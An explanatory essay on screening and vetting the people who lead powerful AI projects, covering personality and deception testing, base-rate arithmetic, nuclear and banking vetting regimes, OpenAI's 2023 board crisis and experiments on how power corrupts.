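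People may be able to fool brain scans too. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis and colleagues (2011) used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to detect whether people were concealing something. They identified everyone who concealed information when the participants used no tricks. When the participants secretly moved their fingers and toes slightly, the success rate fell to 33%.

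### Why self-controlled candidates are the hardest to find

Most of these methods are best at detecting people who are impulsive or careless. Impulsive people lose their tempers in front of witnesses, break laws and give reckless answers. Someone equally callous but self-controlled does few of these things while others are watching. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people know they must avoid exposure and have the intelligence and charm to do it. They might pretend to be the opposite of what they are, as many dictators did by posing as selfless servants of the nation.

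Robert Hare's checklist, which Babiak used on managers, is the best-known measure of psychopathy. It has 20 items worth up to two points each. Researchers divide most of the items into two groups, one covering manipulation, grandiosity, cruelty and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann argue that a person who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, even though the first person's total score is lower.

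A man who scored the maximum on all eight items in the checklist's first group and zero on everything else would have 16 points, well short of the usual threshold of 30. An examiner who looked only at the total would consider him unremarkable.

Psychologists developed and tested much of the science of psychopathy on prisoners, who are convenient to study and often have detailed files. A trait common among prisoners may be part of a callous character, or it may just make people more likely to get caught. Impulsiveness makes arrest more likely, so a researcher who compares psychopathic prisoners with the general public will tend to find that psychopaths are impulsive. A scale built on that finding will be worse at detecting psychopaths who plan ahead.

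This problem would remain even if candidates never lied. Examiners could reduce it by scoring the two groups of traits separately and by studying callous people who have done well in business or politics, but they would first need a way to identify those people. Callous people may also act callously only when it benefits them. A patient man might treat colleagues well for twenty years because he needs them, and examiners could not tell from his record how he will behave once he no longer does.

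### An invented pool of 200 candidates

Suppose that 200 people are candidates for a few powerful posts at AI companies, and that 4% of them, or 8 people, are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous candidates and clears 90% of the rest. These numbers are invented. The results, on average, are:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 6.4 | 19.2 | 25.6 |
| Passed | 1.6 | 172.8 | 174.4 |

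The test rejects about 26 people, and only about 6 of them are dangerous. About three-quarters of the rejections are therefore mistakes, even though the test correctly passes 90% of the harmless candidates. Harmless candidates outnumber dangerous ones by 24 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken rejections.

The people who pass are nevertheless safer than the original pool. If p is the base rate, s the share of dangerous candidates whom the test catches and c the share of harmless ones whom it clears, then the share of dangerous people among those who pass is

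p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

With the figures above, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.864), or about 0.9%, which is a reduction of more than three-quarters in the risk from each appointment. If a board fills five posts at random from the original pool, the chance that at least one goes to a dangerous person is about 18%, compared with about 4.5% if it chooses from those who passed.

If dangerous candidates learn to fake and the test catches only 40% of them, about 2.7% of those who pass are dangerous, and the chance that at least one of five posts goes to a dangerous person rises to about 13%. Faking therefore removes much of the test's benefit, while the test still rejects 19 harmless people.

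To judge how realistic it is for a test to catch 80%, we can connect the example to the validities above by assuming that dangerousness and test scores both follow a bell curve, that "dangerous" means the top 4%, and that the examiner rejects the 26 worst-scoring candidates.

| Correlation between score and dangerousness | Dangerous candidates caught | Dangerous share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
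| 0 | 13% | 4.0% |
| 0.15 | 21% | 3.6% |
| 0.32 | 32% | 3.1% |
| 0.42 | 40% | 2.8% |
| 0.79 | 80% | 0.9% |

Catching 80% requires a correlation of about 0.8, and none of the methods above comes close. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors found correlations of 0.15 and 0.32 between integrity tests and misconduct at work. If a test for dangerous leaders did equally well, it would reduce the risk from 4% to between 3.1% and 3.6%. Examiners can do better by combining methods. Sackett's team found an average validity of 0.47 for job performance across many combinations of interviews, ability tests, integrity tests and other measures. That is clearly better than most single tests but still far from 0.8.

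Even these figures may overstate the test's benefit, because the dangerous candidates who pass are likely to be the cleverest and most self-controlled ones. An 80% fall in the number of dangerous appointments might therefore reduce the harm that leaders do by less than 80%.

### The polygraph calculation

The National Research Council did a similar calculation for polygraph screening of 10,000 hypothetical government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which its committee considered better than anyone should expect of such screening. The index is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so guessing would score 0.5.

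An agency can set the test to be strict or lenient. On the strict setting, 1,606 employees fail, of whom 8 are spies and 1,598 are loyal. On the lenient setting, 41 fail, of whom 2 are spies, and the other 8 spies keep their access. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

In the invented pool of candidates, one in four rejected people is dangerous, compared with one in 200 on the strict polygraph setting. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, which is forty times as high in the invented pool (4%) as in the polygraph example (0.1%). The invented test is also more accurate than the committee's hypothetical polygraph. Both catch 80% of dangerous people, but the invented test wrongly rejects 10% of harmless people, while the polygraph wrongly rejects 16%.

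The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. Yet the strict setting does reduce the share of spies, from 10 in 10,000 among everyone tested to about 2.4 in 10,000 among those who pass. The committee objected to its harms, which included hundreds of ruined careers and the loss of skilled people who would refuse to work under such a system.

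### When mistaken rejections are acceptable

Whether rejecting harmless candidates is justified depends on how much worse it would be to appoint a dangerous one. If a rejected candidate has a 25% chance of being dangerous, rejecting him prevents more harm than it causes, on average, when a dangerous appointment would be more than three times as bad as a mistaken rejection. If the chance is one in 200, a dangerous appointment would have to be about 200 times as bad. Even that condition may hold for control of powerful AI, because a leader who used it to seize a country would do far more than 200 times the harm of a mistaken rejection.

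The harm done by passing over a good candidate depends on who gets the job instead. If 174 people have passed and five posts are open, a board can probably find someone nearly as good. If a company has one outstanding candidate and several mediocre ones, the loss may be serious, since a chief executive who means no harm can still cause a catastrophe through carelessness. A board may be unable to reject a founder who already controls the company.

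A second examination can reduce the number of mistakes. The committee advised agencies that if they used the polygraph, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Suppose that investigators examine the 26 people who failed in the invented example and, like the first test, catch 80% of the dangerous and clear 90% of the harmless. They confirm about 5 of the dangerous candidates and wrongly reject only 2 harmless ones instead of 19, but the share of dangerous people among those who pass rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. These figures assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, though a skilled liar might well fool both.

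Some people object that even an accurate test of character is unfair, because it could count against a candidate who has done nothing wrong. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that tests of malevolence may punish people for innate traits they cannot change. They reply that selection procedures already favour innate traits such as intelligence, and that people accept intrusive checks for top-secret clearances because the stakes are high.

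The objection is weaker for a handful of posts than for ordinary jobs. Nobody has a right to run an AI company or command an army, and a rejected candidate can earn a good living elsewhere. But if newspapers report that he failed a test for psychopathy, he may lose his reputation as well as the post, over a result that is probably wrong. A fair scheme would keep the results confidential and let candidates challenge them.

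Evidence of conduct is also fairer than evidence of traits, because a candidate can dispute it. For example, she can explain why she dismissed an employee, whereas she has no way to dispute the result of a brain scan. For the same reason, rejecting someone after a poor test result and two confirmed incidents of retaliation would be more reasonable than rejecting them after a poor test result alone.

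### AI as the examiner

An AI system can read everything a leader has published, which no human panel has time to do. It might infer her personality from her speeches, judge whether she is lying, or search her record for broken promises. In 2023, Sackett's team noted that comparable evidence on newer methods, such as AI scoring of essays, had not yet accumulated. Some has appeared since, and so far it is not very encouraging.

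Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, gave three language models the transcripts of 555 interviews and asked them to estimate each speaker's personality. The models gave much the same answers when asked again, but the correlation between their estimates and the speakers' own questionnaire scores never exceeded 0.27. The questionnaire was very short, so it may have measured personality poorly. It also measured ordinary traits, and language models might find callousness easier or harder to recognise than shyness.

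Leaders are a difficult case because other people write many of their words. A model that analyses a president's speeches may describe the speechwriter's character instead of the president's. Press conference answers and internal messages would be more informative, but outsiders do not have the messages. A leader who knew that a machine would read his emails could also write them to influence its assessment.

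AI has not proved to be a good lie detector either. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had AI models judge whether people were telling the truth. In one comparison, the AI identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of true statements, because it judged most statements to be lies. In another setting, it leaned towards believing people. At the error rates from the first comparison, an examiner using AI to screen the invented pool of 200 would catch about 7 of the 8 dangerous candidates but also reject about 155 of the 192 harmless ones. Models have improved since both studies and may do better, but nobody should assume so without testing them on people whose honesty is known.

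Searching a long public record looks more promising. A model could compare a chief executive's promises about safety with what her company later did, and list every case where the two differed. Candidates cannot easily rewrite twenty years of court filings and interviews. Human examiners can check each item, which they cannot do with an inference about personality, and they would need to, because models sometimes produce fabricated claims. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons.

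Even an accurate search can mislead. Famous people attract more accusations, true and false, than obscure people, and someone who has spent his career inside a secretive company may have almost no public record. This field also has a particular conflict of interest, because the best models belong to the companies whose leaders they would assess, and a company could train its model to assess its chief executive favorably. An examiner could reduce this risk by comparing results from several companies' models, or by running a model with public weights herself.

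People also behave differently when they know a machine is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed AI valued analysis. A caring leader assessed by AI might therefore seem colder than she is.

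Candidates can use AI to do better on these tests. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2024) tested how well language models could give the ideal answers to personality tests for a particular job. The best model faked better than students did, even on forced-choice questions. In *ChatGPT, can you take my job interview?* (Canagasuriam and Lukacik, 2025), some people used ChatGPT's answers in a recorded interview, and raters gave them higher marks overall but thought them less honest. An examiner can prevent this kind of help by meeting the candidate in person and asking unexpected follow-up questions. But the candidate can still spend weeks beforehand rehearsing with a model, using it to play the examiner and identify answers that sound callous, which until recently required a skilled accomplice.

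### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act limits several of these uses. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates as well as employees. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. A board that used AI to look for signs of deceit in a candidate's expression would probably break the law. The board could still use AI to analyse the text of her speeches, because written words are not biometric data.

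The Act still regulates text analysis, because it classes AI systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Once that part of the law applies, their makers will have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, and a human will have to oversee their use. The Act also forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality. That ban could cover a system that labelled a candidate a likely future criminal because he sounded callous. Systems that help a person evaluate verified evidence of a crime are exempt from it.

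These rules cover the leaders of AI projects unevenly. The employment rules would probably apply to a company appointing a chief executive, but not to a newspaper that used AI to analyse a candidate's speeches before an election, because neither the newspaper nor the voters would be employing the candidate. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government could therefore use AI to analyse the faces of officers who will control military AI, although a company may not do the same to its next chief executive.

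## How nuclear forces and banks vet people, and who could vet the heads of AI projects

American missile officers and the heads of British banks already face vetting that can end their careers. In both systems, someone with authority examines a candidate's record before the appointment, keeps watching afterwards and can take the job away. Neither system relies mainly on personality tests. It is much less clear who could vet the head of an AI project this way.

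### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US military set up the Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's current rules, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), require certification for missile crews, bomber pilots, submarine commanders, many mechanics and guards, and the people who look after launch codes, but not for other staff on the same base, such as cooks. A post is "critical" if its holder has both access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them, and "controlled" if the holder has only access.

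About 66,500 people were in the programme in 1990, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The number had fallen to 10,603 by the end of 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). By then the military had cut its nuclear forces, and the Air Force had begun to vet its security forces, another 36,464 people, under separate rules.

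A "certifying official", usually the unit's commander, decides whether to admit a candidate. The candidate needs a security clearance, normally based on an investigation in the past five years. Medical staff read the candidate's health records, and the candidate takes a drug test. The official then reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The standards include emotional stability, integrity, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". People in certain command-and-control posts can also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

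The checks continue as long as the person holds the post. Officials must observe everyone they have certified "on a frequent and consistent basis" and may look at their medical, police and credit records. Members must report their own problems and those of their colleagues. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

If a doubt arises about someone, the official can suspend them for up to three months and extend the suspension to a year. Someone who no longer meets the standards loses certification. The official must give the reasons in writing within 15 working days, and a second official reviews the decision. GAO found that in the years before 1992, officials permanently removed fewer than 4% of members a year. At the programme's 1990 size, that would be fewer than about 2,700 people. The grounds included drug abuse, negligence, serious crimes and poor health. Removal is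 not a punishment, and the programme encourages people to step aside temporarily when they are under strain.

The removals show that officials use their power, but nobody knows how many disasters the removals prevented, because there is no similar force without the programme for comparison. The programme has missed people it should have caught. In one case from 1989, a serviceman killed three people and then himself. His colleagues knew that he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he would have no problem killing anyone, but nobody told the officials who ran the programme.

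### The missile crews who cheated

Colleagues also kept quiet at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where launch officers shared answers to the monthly exams on handling launch orders. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the cheating ran from November 2011 to November 2013. The Air Force discovered it by accident in January 2014, during a drug investigation that included two Malmstrom officers. Investigators identified 100 crew members as possibly involved and cleared nine of them. The Air Force fired nine commanders, none of whom had cheated, for failing as leaders.

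At one point the Air Force had decertified 92 officers, almost half the launch officers at the base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 Missileers Implicated in Cheating Scandal*. It suspected about 40 of them of cheating. Most of the others had probably known and said nothing. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that their careers depended on scoring 100%. Most could probably have passed honestly. When the Air Force retested the whole missile force, 97 of the first 100 people passed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

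These officers held critical posts, so officials had screened them and were supposed to be observing them. The screening looked for unstable or disloyal individuals, and most of those who cheated were probably neither. They were ordinary officers with a bad incentive, in a group where reporting a friend seemed worse than cheating. A company that vetted its executives one by one could miss the same kind of problem.

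As well as vetting officers, the nuclear forces require at least two of them to launch a missile, and the programme's rules forbid pairing two people who both have only interim certificates. Suppose vetting leaves one officer in 100 willing to misuse a weapon. If partners' failings are unrelated, both members of a pair will be willing in one case in 10,000. But if bad conduct spreads, so that a willing officer's partner has a one-in-five chance of being willing too, both will be willing in one case in 500. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second officer adds less protection when both belong to the same culture.

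According to GAO, reviews that the Pentagon ordered in 2014 also found that the reliability programmes had become so complicated that units focused on preparing for inspections instead of on whether their people were reliable. A later Department of the Air Force manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, simplified the process so that certifying officials could decide more efficiently.

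### The president and Major Hering

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and nobody else has to agree. The reliability programme, under which a mechanic who services missiles must report a drinking problem, applies to the Defense Department's own offices, services and agencies. It does not cover the president, so he does not have to report anything.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked about this gap. He had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam and was training in California to be a launch officer. He told Radiolab (2017) that his instructors taught that each launch officer directly controlled more firepower than all the generals in history. After one class, he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that Hering had assumed there were checks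 to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. It maintained that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, and discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed and lost. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes his question as having "no good answer".

The Air Force had a serious reason to worry, because launch officers who investigated the president's state of mind before turning their keys could weaken deterrence, as Fisher's capsule might have done. A major in a bunker also knows far less than the president about why the order came. But Hering had only asked whether anyone higher up checked the order. He had not refused to launch, yet the Air Force treated the question itself as a sign that he was unsuitable. The system therefore required reliability of the people who carry out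 launch orders without making a similar demand of the president, who alone gives them.

### How Britain vets the heads of banks

Nobody may become the chief executive or chair of a bank in Britain without the regulators' approval. Their "fit and proper" test has three parts: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness.

Since March 2016 this test has been part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when few senior bankers faced any personal penalty for their banks' failures. Many said they had not known what was happening, or that a committee had made the decision. Now each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can punish her unless she took reasonable steps to prevent it.

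The bank is the first to vet candidates for senior posts. It must collect references covering the past six years and be satisfied that a candidate is fit before it asks the regulators to approve her. The regulators can interview her, attach conditions or refuse. Below that level, the bank itself certifies staff who could do significant harm, such as some traders, and must renew each certificate every year. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from statute so that regulators could replace them with cheaper ones.

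The case of Paul Flowers shows how the test can fail. Flowers was a Methodist minister with little experience of banking when the regulator of the time accepted him as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. It had interviewed him, and it wanted the bank to appoint deputy chairmen with financial experience to compensate. In 2013 the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital. Flowers told a parliamentary committee that it had assets of about £3 billion, when the true figure was £47 billion. A newspaper then filmed him apparently buying drugs, and in 2014 he pleaded guilty to drug possession. An interview was unlikely to reveal the drugs, but the regulator knew about his inexperience when it approved him.

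Flowers passed an older and looser version of the test, and so did Jes Staley, whom Barclays chose as chief executive in October 2015. Staley had been a friend of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Mortgage Professional America (2025) reports that he was in contact with Epstein days before Barclays announced his appointment. In 2018 the regulators fined Staley about £640,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter of complaint, but let him keep his job.

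In October 2019 Jes Staley approved a letter from Barclays to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, about his relationship with Epstein. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Staley v FCA* (2025), the letter said that the two were not close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. But in emails the regulator obtained, Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). Staley left Barclays in 2021 and denied that the letter was misleading.

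In June 2025 the tribunal ruled against Staley. Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) explains that the tribunal found he knew the letter was inaccurate and had recklessly let it mislead the regulator. The tribunal upheld a ban that stops him from holding any senior post in the industry. His fine was £1,107,306.92, according to the FCA's *James Edward Staley* (2025). The FCA had wanted to fine him £1.8 million, but the tribunal reduced the amount after Barclays withheld his deferred pay, according to Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management* (2025).

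The ruling is in one sense a success for the regime, because a regulator proved a powerful man's dishonesty from documents, without having to prove anything about his personality, and he had a fair chance to answer. But it came more than five years after the letter, when he had already left the bank. Banks can usually survive a delay like that, but it would be far too long for a leader who could cause irreversible harm in a few days.

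The evidence that the newer regime improved conduct is weak. In a review published in 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other regulator, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Formal refusals are rare, which could mean that banks put forward only good candidates, that they quietly withdraw weak ones, or that the test is easy to pass. A better study would compare misconduct in firms that joined the regime in 2016 with misconduct in similar firms that joined later.

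### Watkins's proposal for AI chiefs

Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the Swiss business school IMD, proposed in November 2023 that society should treat the heads of AI companies like people with access to weapons of mass destruction. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"*, he argued that overconfidence, narcissism and Machiavellianism can help an ordinary technology company grow, for example by attracting investors to an unproven product, but that with AI the same traits could contribute to a catastrophe. He wanted "lighter and wiser personalities" to oversee the leaders' decisions, and to bar leaders who made "dark decisions" from working at AI firms.

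Watkins included a test of 40 statements, which he said was an illustration and not a real instrument. He thought its first three sections, on impulse control, mistrust and lack of empathy, would be enough to exclude dark personalities. But they would be more likely to exclude candid people, since it is easy to fake answers to this kind of questionnaire. The three sections also contain nothing about lying or manipulating others. The statement "I am a risk-taker" would count against almost any founder. Another section treats "I worry a lot about making mistakes" as a sign of an anxiety disorder, though many people would want the head of an AI company to worry about making mistakes.

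Watkins's article also shows how easily an examiner can read too much into a detail. He questioned the fitness of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly because *The New Yorker* reported that Altman had told the founders of one of his companies that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. Stockpiling gas masks might mean that a man cares mostly about his own survival, but it might equally mean that he takes catastrophic risks seriously.

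A deeper problem with the comparison to nuclear forces is that commanders can vet candidates because they outrank them. Watkins writes that trained psychologists assess the people who control nuclear weapons, but in the reliability programme commanders make the decision, and a mental health specialist sees a candidate only when something suggests the need. The British regime for banks is a closer model, but it works only because a bank needs a licence.

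| | US missile officer | Head of a British bank | Head of a US AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the appointment | A commander | The bank's board and the regulators | The board, or in practice a controlling founder |
| Who watches afterwards | The commander and colleagues | The board and the regulators | The board |
| Who can remove the person | The commander, with a second official's approval | The board; the regulators can also impose a ban | The board, unless the leader controls it |
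| What counts as failure | Unreliable or unstable behaviour | Dishonesty, incompetence or unsound finances | Whatever the board decides |

The jobs also call for different virtues. A missile officer is reliable if he carries out a valid order exactly, but the head of an AI project has to decide what the orders should be, so a test for steadiness and obedience would miss much of what the job requires. A military unit can also usually replace a suspended officer within hours, while a company might struggle for months to replace its founder.

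### What happened when OpenAI's board refused its leader

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI tried to remove the company's leader, Sam Altman. It was the most important test so far of whether anyone can remove such a leader. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were unusually free to act because they did not answer to shareholders and, as IMD notes, had no financial stake in the company's success.

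Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him. During those days the directors did not publicly explain what he had lied about, so staff had little reason to side with them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

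The new board hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Altman returned to the board.

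More came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a federal judge sent to a jury in January 2026. The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises, but Sutskever also testified under oath about Altman's dismissal. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. He described the dismissal as rushed and the board as inexperienced.

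The testimony makes the board's concern look more serious and its procedure worse. If the directors had interviewed several witnesses to the same events, they would have known which accusations they could prove. They also needed a successor whom the staff would accept. Even with better preparation, they might still have failed, because the employees and Microsoft could destroy the company by leaving, and both preferred Altman.

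### Who could refuse an AI leader now

Amodei has admitted that only his own company chose him for this role. Asked on American television in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." In *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that he used those words about a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that he called for regulation. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". That pressure is a reason to have someone outside the business judge its leaders.

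Anthropic's answer is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company. The trust has the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and those directors could dismiss Amodei, so on paper he has a superior. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In a fight over his dismissal, which has not yet happened, the trustees would also face the same threat of a staff walkout that defeated OpenAI's board.

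OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but largely the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

The AI safety accord that six companies reached with the White House in September 2026 adds a board committee and an outside auditor at each company, which could help vet leaders indirectly. An auditor might discover that a chief executive had ignored warnings, and an independent committee would be an obvious place to report this. But the accord is voluntary and covers a company's controls, not its leaders' characters. The board would also have to act on the auditor's findings, and if the chief executive controls the board, those findings could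 do no more than embarrass him.

No major AI law makes an executive pass a fitness test. The EU's AI Act, California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act place duties on companies, such as publishing safety plans or reporting serious incidents. In 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for companies that build advanced AI, but the proposed conditions concerned risk management and testing, not the people in charge. A licensing regulator could still reject a company's choice of leader by withholding the licence, a power that Watkins's idea lacks.

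American security rules come closest to a test for the heads of AI projects. A company that wants classified contracts needs a facility clearance, and the person in charge of the cleared business needs a personal clearance. AI companies that do secret work for the Pentagon therefore already have some vetted managers. But a company can put the secret work in a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent company's executives from it. That protects the secrets but doesn't restrict what those executives do with the company's models.

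Heads of government face even less formal vetting. An American president must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and a resident for 14 years. Presidents need no security clearance and take no required medical or psychological exam, though many of the officials they appoint undergo FBI checks and Senate hearings. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not add to the Constitution's qualifications for members of Congress, and by the same reasoning, a character test for presidents would probably need a constitutional amendment. A British prime minister needs the confidence of the House of Commons but takes no official character test.

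Voters do the screening instead, and a long campaign shows them a lot about how a candidate behaves under pressure. Their great advantage over a panel of examiners is that their choice gives the winner a right to govern. Experts who try to screen candidates for them can easily become partisan. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was fit to be president. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 declared him unfit, though almost none had met him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later barred its members from giving such opinions.

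Removing a president after the election is harder still. Removal by impeachment requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but the president chose nearly all of them, and if he objects, they need a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress. A government that vetted the heads of AI companies would thus hold them to a standard its own leader never had to meet.

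### When vetting becomes a test of loyalty

J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and after the war he became one of the American government's most influential scientific advisers. In 1949 he and the rest of an advisory committee recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but President Truman decided to go ahead. Oppenheimer also made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953.

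That December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the next spring a three-man board held hearings. Some of the charges were serious. He had many communist friends in the 1930s and early 1940s, and he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But the government had known most of this for years and had let him keep his clearance. The charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Meanwhile the FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.

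The board found that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". In June 1954 the commission agreed, four to one. Its majority cited his associations and "fundamental defects" in his character, and said it did not object to his opinions. His clearance would have expired the next day anyway. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, saying the process had been flawed and unfair.

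Oppenheimer's case is instructive because his lies were a legitimate subject for vetting. Almost everyone with a long career has done something wrong, so an examiner who wants to punish dissent seldom has to invent a fault and can simply choose whose faults to investigate. The same could happen to the head of an AI company. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in early 2026, an examiner appointed by the administration might have called the refusal arrogance or a lack of allegiance. A vague standard would have made that easy, and the nuclear programme's "positive attitude" requirement shows how readily rule-makers adopt one.

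Courts and regulators have already developed some safeguards for people being vetted. William Greene, general manager of a company that made flight simulators for the US Navy, lost his clearance in 1953 because of statements by people he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and, in most cases, the right to cross-examine their accusers. Staley had comparable rights and could take his case to a tribunal independent of the FCA.

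A scheme for AI leaders could adopt these rights and restrict examiners to conduct they can prove, such as lying to a board or punishing someone who reported a danger. It could forbid questions about political party, public criticism of the government and refusal of particular contracts. No single official should appoint all the examiners, and they should serve fixed terms that outlast an election. The examiners could publish how many people they refuse each year and on what grounds, without naming anyone, so outsiders could see whether critics of the government fail more often than its supporters.

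These protections take time, and a leader may do great damage while waiting for a hearing. The nuclear programme suspends people first and decides later, which causes little disruption when another officer can take over the shift. Suspending the head of an AI company for three months could cripple it, and an unscrupulous government might open a case just to get the leader suspended. It would be safer to let examiners require a second person's signature on the leader's most dangerous decisions, such as releasing a new model or removing its safeguards, while the case continues. The leader would stay in charge of everything else.

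## What power and competition do to a leader after appointment

Vetting tests a candidate before he takes the job. The results can become outdated if power changes him, and they may matter little if his rivals leave him few choices. The nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt". This is hard to confirm from history, because corrupt people may also be keener to gain power. Psychologists have therefore run experiments that give power to randomly chosen people and observe how they use it.

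### Experiments that hand out power at random

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with students at a Swiss business school. In the first, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 students to be leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points worth real money with followers in the same room. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. She could give up 10 points to raise each follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points by reducing her followers' combined pay by 60.

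Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and took 180 in total from their followers. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later repeated this design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table gives the share of leaders who took money at their followers' expense. The first column contains estimates from a statistical model and the second contains simple proportions.

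| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders with the extra option took more often, but the effect of having more followers appeared only in the first. The effect of the extra option is also fragile. In the second experiment, it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their groups were very small, which made anonymity weaker.

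Whether the extra option corrupted anyone is also debatable. It paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish choice, so some leaders may have been willing all along to harm others for 150 points but not for 50. The distinction hardly matters for vetting, because an examiner who had watched these people turn down 50 points would have passed them in either case.

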